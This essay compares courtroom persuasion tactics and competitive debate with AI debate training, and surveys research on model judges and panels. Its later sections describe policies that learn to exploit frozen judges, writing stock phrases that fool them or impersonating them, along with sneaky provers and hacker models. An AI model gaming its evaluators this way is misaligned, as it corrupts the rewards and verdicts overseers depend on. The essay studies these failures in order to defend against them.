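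Studies of anchoring in court cases go back at least to 1959. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 experimental studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the anchor moved the average answer by 0.58 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who has seen a high anchor will name a higher figure than a random person who hasn't about 66% of the time. The paper also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would mean the true effect is smaller. However, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger analysis that isn't limited to law, still found a large effect after correcting for this bias.

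Jurors can reasonably award more when a plaintiff demands more, since the demand may be evidence of how badly the plaintiff was hurt. But in a 1996 experiment that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, higher demands raised awards without changing how severe people thought the injury was. In experiments on criminal sentencing, participants chose sentences closer to a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the number was random.

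Lawyers disagree about whether a demand can be too high. Some say an absurd number destroys the lawyer's credibility and may lose the case. Suppose a jury would award $1 million without any demand, and that its final award gives 70% weight to that figure and 30% to the demand. Asking for $2 million then brings $1.3 million, and asking for $10 million brings $3.7 million. The higher demand yields more on average unless it cuts the chance of winning by about 65%, for example from 60% to 21%, so a mild loss of credibility wouldn't deter lawyers from making it.

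Some experiments have found that absurd demands backfire, but others found that people move towards even extremely high ones. State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics* reports a case in which 83% of the mock jurors thought the plaintiff was asking for too much, and many said so while deliberating. All three mock juries still awarded over $40 million, far more than the defendant had expected. No jury heard a lower demand, so we can't tell how much of the award was due to the high one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed a trick were no longer swayed by it on average, but the Montana example suggests that noticing may not be enough.

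Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, tested three ways the defence can respond to the plaintiff's damages figure: ignore it, attack it, or offer a much lower one. In a randomized experiment with a shortened medical malpractice trial, they combined these three defence closing arguments with two for the plaintiff. Defence lawyers had worried that naming any figure would sound like an admission of liability, but Campbell and colleagues found no such effect.

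*Anchors Away* (Magnus, 2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, reports that offering a lower number reduced the award by 43% compared with ignoring the plaintiff's number and by 76% compared with attacking it. If both percentages refer to the same measure of the award, attacking the number more than doubled the award compared with ignoring it, which is surprising enough to call for caution. Magnus also lists an earlier study in which a lower number had no effect. Still, the result is awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on opponents exposing tricks. Here the best response was to use the same trick in the opposite direction, so the award depends partly on two numbers that the lawyers chose for their effect.

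### The Reptile method

In 2009, David Ball and Don Keenan published *Reptile*, a manual for plaintiffs' lawyers. It claims that a primitive part of jurors' brains takes over when they sense danger, so it advises lawyers to present the case as a matter of public safety by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule, that this endangers the whole community, and that a verdict for the plaintiff will reduce the danger. Kanasky, a consultant to defendants, summarizes the method as "Safety Rule + Danger = Reptile".

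According to *Reptile Theory Strategy* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Ball and Keenan argued in their book that campaigners for limits on lawsuits had used the approach first, by frightening the public about what lawsuits do to the economy.

The method spread through publications and courses on both sides. In 2014, Advocate Magazine's *Empowering the damages expert with the Reptile theory* taught plaintiffs' lawyers to apply it to expert testimony about damages. CLM reports that defence lawyers have studied the strategy and devised responses since the book appeared.

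The science behind it is poor. In 2010, trial consultants writing in The Jury Expert, a magazine for their profession, objected that the book gets brain anatomy wrong. They also disputed its claim to make victory predictable, because a lawyer can't know whether a frightened juror will fight, flee or freeze. Kanasky agrees that the theory is invalid but argues that the tactics work for other reasons. Many defence lawyers think the method makes jurors angry, but CLM's *The Angry Jury Myth* points out that Ball and Keenan want jurors who are proud to protect their community.

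All these judgements come from people who teach trial methods or advise one side. Reports of large verdicts don't show that the method works, because the lawyers who take such courses may be more ambitious, prepare better or choose stronger cases. A fair test would compare similar cases argued with and without the method. The evidence that Reptile tactics win trials is therefore much weaker than the evidence for anchoring.

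In training, Judge Y's pattern F would spread because it earned rewards, even though nobody could explain it. Reptile came with a simple explanation that lawyers found convincing, so it could have spread even if it had won no extra cases. Because lawyers share their methods, a tactic that persuades lawyers can spread as easily as one that persuades juries.

### Rules that answer a tactic

Courts and legislatures can forbid a tactic once they recognize it. American courts have long restricted the "golden rule" argument, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place. Such limits apply to defendants too. In *Conn v. Alfstad*, a 2011 Iowa appeal that Reynolds describes in slides for defence lawyers, the defence had told jurors that a verdict for the plaintiff would be like hitting a casino jackpot, and that the public was watching them. The court ruled both remarks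 improper, the second because it asked the jury to decide on grounds outside the case. Reptile's appeal to community safety comes close to being improper for the same reason.

Georgia has gone further and restricted anchoring by statute. Thompson Hine's *Georgia Tort Reform* explains that lawyers there could previously argue the monetary value of pain and suffering at any point in a trial, as long as the argument fitted the evidence. The new law, which took effect on 21 April 2025 according to LegiScan's *GA SB68* (2025), requires such arguments to have a rational connection to the evidence of noneconomic damages. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes* gives examples of what the law is meant to stop, such as comparing the plaintiff's pain to a sports star's salary or the price of a work of art.

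The law also prevents lawyers from holding back a figure until the defence can no longer answer it. According to Alston & Bird (2025), a lawyer with the right to a rebuttal may name a figure in it only if they already named one in their first closing argument. The critic in the Qwen project exploited a similar gap by reversing its position in the last turn. HunterMaclean's *Summary of SB 68 Tort Reform* (2025) adds that if a lawyer breaks the rules, the court may tell jurors to ignore the argument or order a new trial. Telling jurors to ignore a number is probably a weak remedy, because people follow even numbers they know to be random.

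The law leaves some room for anchoring. Lawyers may still ask for a high figure if they can connect it to the evidence, and they may still ask potential jurors some questions about the size of a verdict. Alston & Bird thought it was too early to tell what effect the changes would have.

The law's supporters weren't neutral either. All 26 sponsors were Republicans, and Alston & Bird expected that the law could benefit defendants and Georgia businesses. ATRA, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, describes the anchoring provision in *Comprehensive Tort Reform* in almost the same words as Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies. Lower awards are more accurate only if the earlier awards were too high. A developer who changes a debate's rules after discovering a trick, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limit, at least has no stake in which debater wins.

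### Litigants who play for the next case

Legal scholars call litigants who go to court often "repeat players", and one of their advantages is that they can lobby for better rules. Galanter distinguished them from "one-shotters" in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 essay that he called speculative. An accident victim or a divorcing couple may go to court only once. Insurance companies and prosecutors go constantly and have little at stake in any one case, so they can risk losing some cases to do better over the whole series. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, a later article, adds that repeat players can modify a legal strategy from one case to the next.

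In some legal systems, including the American one, a court's ruling on a point of law influences later cases. Suppose a manufacturer expects 200 claims of $100,000 each over the same faulty part. A ruling that lowers every claimant's chance of winning by 5 percentage points would save it

200 × $100,000 × 0.05 = $1,000,000

or ten times what is at stake in the case that produces the ruling. The manufacturer can therefore afford to pay a claimant with a dangerously good case the full $100,000 to settle, and then fight a weaker claimant all the way to the highest court. The claimants, who each have one claim, gain nothing from a ruling that helps the other 199. Galanter expected precedents to favour repeat players for this reason.

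This is optimization across cases, but it changes the judge as well as the arguments, because later judges have to apply the new rule. Debaters who train against a frozen judge can't do this, and they can't settle a debate that might set a bad example.

Galanter supported his argument with figures for the US Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. The office approved appeals in only a tenth of the cases the government had lost and could appeal, whereas its opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of its appeals, but appellants in general won about two thirds, so this selectivity didn't give it a much better win rate. Its advantage was clearest when the other side appealed. It won 56% of those cases between 1964 and 1966, compared with about a third for respondents in general. The political scientist whose figures Galanter used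 attributed the government's success partly to expertise and to the trust the office had built with the justices.

Later scholars disagree about how much repetition matters. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* says that much research confirms the relative success of repeat players, but *A Classic at 25* (1999) says that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing is important to litigation. Much of the research compares organizations with individuals, and organizations usually have more money as well as more cases. Employees may also interfere with an organization's long-term strategy. Galanter mentions insurance staff who let a large claim go to trial, even though settling would be better for the company, because approving the payment could damage their careers.

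### Competitive debate

Competitive debate is closer to debate training than a trial is. The same students debate round after round, receive a verdict each time, and often know the judge's preferences in advance. In American policy debate, which high schools and colleges have practised for generations, one two-person team proposes a government action and another argues against it. The general topic stays the same for a year.

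The most striking feature to an outsider is the speed. Southworth's *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* reports that debaters in the final of the National Debate Tournament, the main college championship, spoke at just over 200 words per minute in 1949 and at 318 in 1990. The number of quotations grew even more, from 62 read by the two teams combined in the 1969 final to 192 in the 1984 final.

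More recent figures are mostly estimates. Johnson (2021), in *Dartmouth Forensic Union Debates at Top Speed*, puts the speed of a team that won the national championship that spring at up to 350 words per minute. A university debate director gave The Spokesman-Review the same figure when the tournament came to Spokane in 2025. Justin Eckstein, a former debate director, wrote in Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) that some debaters reach 400. The increase seems to have slowed or stopped, perhaps because nobody can speak much faster and still be understood by the judge.

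Complaints about debaters' delivery go back at least to 1918, when a Minnesota professor published an article making many of the criticisms still heard today, according to the debate website The 3NR (2020). The modern form of fast speaking, known as spreading, is meant to produce more arguments than the other team has time to answer. Debaters generally treat an unanswered argument as true, so a team that makes fifteen arguments against opponents who have time to answer twelve wins the other three regardless of their merit.

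Eckstein gives an example from the 2012 final, where the negative team argued that President Obama needed to save his political influence for a trade bill. If the affirmative team had not answered, the judge would have had to accept that the affirmative's proposal led to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. According to *America*, high school debaters have similarly argued that a new retirement programme would start a nuclear war.

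The rule about unanswered arguments is the kind of systematic error that matters for training, because debaters can cause it at will by making more arguments than their opponents can answer. The time limit didn't prevent this, because debaters spoke faster. Kenton and colleagues limited the number of words instead, so their critic couldn't get around the limit by talking faster, though it could still make more objections by explaining each one less.

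In a column from about 2003, Cheshier, who directed debate at Georgia State University, called fast speaking a "tragedy of the commons" because each debater gains by going faster and no single judge has much reason to stop it. He advised students not to ask for a win on the grounds that the other team was too fast, since most judges wouldn't agree. He suggested that they could instead refuse to answer an incomprehensible argument and dare the judge to reward it. He had recommended this for years but had never seen a student try it.

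One study found no link between success at tournaments and fast speech, large amounts of evidence or jargon. These tactics may never have worked, or all serious competitors may use them, so that nobody gains an advantage, as in the earlier example where both debaters use jargon. Cheshier thought that slower debaters could often win by giving their four best answers to an argument instead of fifteen weaker ones.

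### How judges and debaters shape each other

Debate judges often publish statements of what they value, called judging paradigms. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017) describes judges who reward eloquence, judges who want particular issues covered, and judges who claim to start as a blank slate and accept whatever rules the debaters argue for. In a case study of a 2014 championship final, Corbit concludes that these preferences directly affected how the teams prepared. Jurors don't publish such statements, though a lawyer may know something about a judge's habits.

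The judges have changed along with the debaters. When Southworth competed in 1969, judges didn't read the evidence after a debate. By 1975, he recalls, virtually all of them did. Debaters then had even more reason to bring evidence, and they could favour judges who read it when ranking judges by preference. Most judges are also coaches or former debaters. Corbit reports that judges at first criticized fast, technical debating in their written decisions, but later accepted it and taught it to their own students.

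Some coaches founded new leagues to get away from this style. Corbit says that one of these leagues, the Cross-Examination Debate Association, soon adopted the tactics it had condemned. This suggests that the style comes from the incentives and not just from one league's traditions. The evidence is imperfect because the new leagues drew on the same coaches and debaters, who could have brought their habits with them, and because Corbit was arguing for his own judging method.

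### Drift from truth or from the audience

Fast debating is clearly harder for ordinary listeners to follow. Eckstein cites studies that put the limit of easy comprehension at around 210 words per minute, which finalists had nearly reached by 1949. But a trained judge takes notes in shorthand, reads the evidence afterwards and can follow far more. Speed could even help such a judge, because debaters can raise more of the relevant arguments in the time available. Southworth notes that coaches in 1948 complained of claims without proof, and that nobody could make the same complaint about the debaters of the 1990s.

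The rule about unanswered arguments is more likely to lead debaters away from the truth. It makes a weak argument valuable if the opponents are likely to miss it, which encourages teams to look for obscure claims. Eckstein argues that debaters come to value evidence more for helping them win than for its accuracy, since nobody has time to check each source. But judges adopt the rule openly as part of the game, and may vote for a team because of its unanswered claim that a pension reform would cause a nuclear war, even though they know it wouldn't.

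Nobody can measure how large this drift is, because policy debates have no answer key for calculating judge accuracy or proposal accuracy, the measures used in the training experiments. Teams also argue both sides over the course of a tournament, so winning isn't evidence that their position was right. Competitive debate does show that people who face frequent verdicts can develop a style that outsiders can't judge. If AI debaters did the same in front of a model judge, people auditing the transcripts would have the same difficulty.

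### Speed, volume and copying

The changes in these human examples took decades. Georgia restricted anchoring 66 years after the first studies, and the speaking rate in debate finals rose by about half over 41 years. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' proposer was already impersonating the judge less than a third of the way through a single training run.

The difference in volume is just as large. The 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions took decades to accumulate and had 8,549 participants in total. In the longest runs of Egashira and colleagues, a policy received verdicts on about fifteen times that many answers.

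Lawyers also copy tactics imperfectly. Someone who reads *Reptile* or attends a seminar may apply the method badly to a new case, or may decide that it is dishonest and refuse to use it. All copies of a trained policy have any trick the policy has learned, in the same form. But a developer who discovers the trick can go back to weights saved before it appeared and train again under different rules. Georgia can forbid lawyers to compare pain to the price of a painting, but they will still know that mentioning large numbers works.

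Lawyers could close part of this gap by using language models as mock jurors. El and Zou's simulated customers judged thousands of sales pitches, and simulated jurors could judge thousands of closing speeches. A firm that used those judgments to tune its speeches would be optimizing against roughly as many verdicts as a training run does. The tricks it found would work in court only if real jurors shared the simulated jurors' weaknesses.

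## The same judge every time or a new jury for each case

Advocates in court get far fewer verdicts than debaters in training. American courts also usually pick a new jury for each trial, while Kenton and colleagues kept one judge model unchanged for a whole training run. These two differences occur together, so it is hard to tell whether the risk in training comes from the large number of verdicts or from using the same judge for all of them.

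A frozen judge stays the same while the debaters train against it. A fresh panel is a group of judges drawn anew for each case. A learning judge changes after a debater has fooled it, so the same trick works less well next time. In real courts, a jury is a fresh panel, while a professional judge who sits in one town for twenty years is close to a frozen judge for the local lawyers, except for what the judge learns from appeals.

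### Quirks and shared biases

A judge's systematic errors can be personal or shared by nearly all judges. For example, one juror in twelve might trust anyone who cites building codes by number, while all jurors might slightly favor the more confident speaker.

If a debater knows that the juror with the quirk will decide the case alone, citing codes might raise the debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. On a fresh panel of twelve, only one member on average has the quirk. If the debater's reward is the share of votes it wins, citing codes then raises its expected reward by 20/12, or about 1.7 points. If the debater's confidence moves every juror by 5 points, it adds 5 points with either one juror or twelve.

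A majority verdict magnifies both effects, because small shifts in each juror's odds add up. With eleven jurors who vote independently at even odds, the quirk raises the chance of winning by about 4.5 points, and the shared bias raises it by about 13. A developer who uses panels should therefore reward debaters by vote share, as Kenton and colleagues did with their eight votes, rather than by majority verdict.

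Even with a fresh panel, a speech can gain the full 20 points again if all twelve jurors have different quirks worth 20 points each and it appeals to every one of them. A word limit would make that harder. Appealing to a single quirk still gains 1.7 points, which training could pick up over 100,000 episodes unless citing codes takes space from facts that would add more.

### How policies learn a frozen judge's weaknesses

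A policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge only after its answers have happened to trigger a weakness often enough. In the main experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the policies started by using known tricks in 1% or 2% of their answers. One judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The policy began to exploit this at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Without this head start, only 5 of a policy's 76,800 answers triggered the weakness, and it never learned to exploit the judge.

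If each answer went to a different judge and only one judge in twelve had the weakness, the policy would need about 3,600 attempts to collect 300 acceptances. If the answers were wrong, the other judges would reject the remaining 3,300, and those rejections would teach the policy to drop the trick.

A new judge can also reveal what a policy has learned. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small judges and then scored them with a much larger model. All the policies eventually got very high scores from their own judges. Under the larger model, scores fell very low for policies whose judge didn't reason before answering, so those policies had mostly learned their judge's quirks. Scores fell less for policies trained with a reasoning judge.

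However, a good score from a new judge doesn't prove that a policy is honest. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), reasoning judges also produced policies that scored well with a stronger judge they had not been trained against, partly through adversarial outputs, which exploit a judge's errors.

### How different model judges really are

A panel of language models is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

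n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. n_eff equals n if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

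Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on three sets of questions of this kind. A human jury may therefore be more diverse than a panel of models, but its members also share many errors. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew answers at random from the pooled results and did not track individual people across questions.

More capable models may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies where one was known to be better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

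A panel of six leading models was worth 1.9 judges, and adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. This resembles the choice between Judge X and Judge Y. The three strong models are better for a single decision, but the mixed panel may be harder for a policy to exploit, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test that.

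Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs of models in that study came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent pattern. When they added a second copy of a judge, trained from a different random starting point, the panel gained the equivalent of only 0.11 judges. So a developer can't get a fresh jury by running the same model again with a new seed, and probably can't get one by rewording its prompt.

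These correlations are averages over ordinary questions, whereas training selects for unusual ones. Hossain and colleagues showed how misleading an average can be. They changed the reference answers on some pairs so that judges who favoured a reply for its position were wrong on the same pairs. As they increased the number of such pairs, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell and the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 judges instead of 3.4.

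### What a majority vote can buy

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. They also suggested giving more weight to people who judge well and training people to judge better. A panel of twelve judges takes twelve times as much work as a single judge.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated what a panel gains when someone selects the best of K replies by the panel's average score. If each judge's error has variance σ², the variance of the average error is

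v = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

for J judges. Under their assumptions about the errors, and if the judges aren't too generous or too harsh on the question as a whole, the winning reply's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With ρ = 0.4, twelve judges reduce this limit to 67% of its value for a single judge. No number of judges reduces it below 63%.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives confident speakers five extra points, the scores are the same as if confident speakers really were five points better, and only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

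One test of panels used school mathematics problems and a weak model that solved only 3% of them per attempt. Using five judges instead of one to choose among the model's replies raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, to 10%, and made the scores less inflated. Averaging the judges' scores worked about as well as more complicated ways of combining them.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran the most direct test of a panel in training, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to how likely a judge thought its answer was to be correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90%, then collapsed in longer runs while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A panel of four judges made the reward smoother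 but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found arguments that most of the judges accepted.

This agrees with *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), which found that combining several reward models reduced hacking without eliminating it. Panels worked better when the models differed from the start of training, not just in the last stage. But Rentschler and Roberts used the same four judges throughout, so they did not test a fresh panel. Drawing four judges at random from a pool of fifty for each answer might have worked better against individual judges' quirks, though not against phrases that nearly all fifty would accept.

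### Audits by people

The 2018 debate proposal included human checks on the learned judge. These checks take less work once a trick that fools the judge has become common. If the trick appears in one debate in a thousand, the developer has to audit about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If training has spread it to one debate in ten, 30 audits give nearly the same chance. Developers should therefore keep auditing recent debates throughout training instead of approving a judge once at the start.

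A small audit at the start can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt had been tuned until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 test cases. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9%. In the same project, an automatic optimizer found that a judge favoured certain keywords and put them into a standard introduction to every explanation, which raised the scores without adding any information.

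The judge may need the correct answer for only a few questions. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer in 10% of its evaluations, accuracy remained stable, and at 1% accuracy declined only slightly. In a run of 100,000 answers, 1% would be 1,000 evaluations with a known answer.

Surprisingly, 1% was enough, perhaps partly because the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "yes". A judge that has seen the right answer might give a wrong one a probability of 1 in 20,000, for a reward of about −10. One such result in a hundred lowers the average reward by 0.1, which roughly cancels the gain from moving the judge from 90% to 100% on all the others. A judge that only accepts or rejects couldn't impose such a large penalty, so the method may need more known answers in ordinary debate training.

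### Judges that learn from being fooled

A developer can also retrain the judge on the arguments that fooled it. In their 2018 experiment with digits, Irving and colleagues avoided training the judge together with the debaters, because joint training requires knowing the right answers.

When some answers are known, a judge can be trained in a prover-verifier game. The judge, called the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones while a prover learns to persuade it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea and proved that the order of play matters. The game can have bad solutions if the prover commits to a strategy first, whereas a verifier that commits first has to choose a way of judging that withstands the prover's best response.

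Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier trained on solutions from all earlier provers, with labels showing which were correct.
2. The prover trained against the new verifier. When told to be helpful, it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. When told to be sneaky, it earned most for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted.

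Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, but the sneaky ones fooled them more often. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

The verifier is still a frozen judge within each round, and the prover can exploit it until the next round begins. In a reproduction described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the helpful prover's accuracy started to fall after some training within the early rounds. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover couldn't match the helpful prover's score with the verifier, so the team stopped. The verifier may have become hard to fool, or the sneaky prover may have needed more training.

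Other designs look for a judge's weaknesses before the main policy finds them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a reward model while avoiding detection by another, the Auditor. The Hacker's reward includes λ ln A, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a reply is genuine and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a reply loses about 0.1 if A is 90% and about 2.3 if A is 10%. The Hacker therefore has to find exploits that the Auditor can't yet detect, which are the ones the Auditor most needs to be trained on.

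A judge doesn't necessarily learn just because it changes. In one version of Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, the judge was the policy itself, so it changed with every training step. Using this judge instead of a frozen copy made little difference in ordinary runs, and in longer runs the policy learned to fool the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and judge that adapt to each other can settle on errors they both accept, so they need an outside check.

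### A protocol for errors in unknown places

Panels don't remove shared biases, and retraining requires known answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a different approach. It assumes that people are systematically wrong on some questions and that nobody knows which ones. It also assumes that these questions are rare, making up at most a share ε of those drawn from some distribution μ, such as the questions people normally answer.

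The protocol lets the critic overrule people on a limited number of questions:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. The developer saves a copy of the critic, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. The developer asks Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ and checks that it rejects people's answers to no more than a share ε of them.
4. The debate begins. Whenever it depends on a person's answer that Cliff would reject, the critic can replace that answer with any other.

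The copy is necessary because a full list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down. Cliff returns to its saved state after every question, so it can't count its rejections or become stricter during the debate. The check also takes little work, because no person has to answer the sampled questions. If the limit is 1% and Cliff rejects 2%, a sample of 2,000 questions will contain about 40 rejections, rather than the 20 expected at the limit.

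If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size. For example, if the case for a bridge's safety depends on one engineer's opinion of one photograph, the critic can reject that opinion, and the proposer loses even if the engineer was right. To win, the proposer needs enough separate evidence that no permitted set of rejections can defeat its case.

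Irving points out that the choice of μ is a serious problem. Trained debaters may steer people towards strange questions they would rarely meet otherwise. People could be wrong about all of these strange questions and still be wrong on less than 1% of ordinary ones. A developer can measure which questions come up in debates, but still has to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Cliff may also have to work out too much before the debate starts, and Irving isn't sure how well the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

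In a comment, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. He also doubted that many true claims have arguments robust enough to win. He gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop, with a judge who always knows the answer. Only a tiny fraction of the judge's possible answers bear on this program, so the critic could overrule all of them. Similarly, if only 60 out of 10,000 typical questions concern a particular bridge, a critic allowed to reject 100 answers can reject all the evidence that the bridge is safe.

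Irving replied that developers who know μ can sometimes estimate ε by giving teams of experts more time to produce more accurate answers. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the most caution a developer can apply while the system still makes useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

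His reply didn't address the example of the computer program. A developer could partly answer that example by defining μ more narrowly, for example as questions about bridges, so that the critic could reject only 1% of those questions. But people may be wrong about more than 1% of questions in a narrow, difficult field, in which case the protocol's assumption would fail.

### A million trials before one juror

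If a court tried a million disputes with the same two advocates and the same juror, and erased the juror's memory after every verdict, an advocate would need only about 200 trials to detect a trick worth 20 points with this juror, using the trick in half of them. Over a million trials, even something as senseless as pattern F could show up in the results. The court would lose the protection of changing juries and giving each advocate only a few verdicts.

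Even if the same juror decided every case, trials would still differ from training in other ways. Each dispute would involve real people, and an innocent defendant convicted because of a trick would still go to prison. The advocates could refuse to use a trick they considered dishonest. Because they have separate minds, one might also keep winning with a trick until the other noticed it, whereas in self-play both debaters learn it at once. A juror who remembered earlier trials would learn to resist the trick only if someone told them which of their verdicts had been wrong, and courts often never find out.

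If a training run never used the same judge twice, and the judges really differed from one another, a policy couldn't gain much from one judge's quirks. In this respect, training would resemble a court with changing juries. But every verdict would still adjust the policy's weights, without anyone deciding whether the winning tactic was honest. No verdict would bind anyone, and the developer would still keep the policy and discard the verdicts.

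Even with a new judge for every debate, the number of verdicts would also matter, because judges can share biases. A trick worth 5 percentage points with every juror would take about 3,100 trials to detect, far more than a lawyer has but few for a training run. Mock juries can reveal such a trick to lawyers, because a shared bias also affects jurors they have never met. This is why a large damages demand can influence jury after jury, even though each hears only one case.
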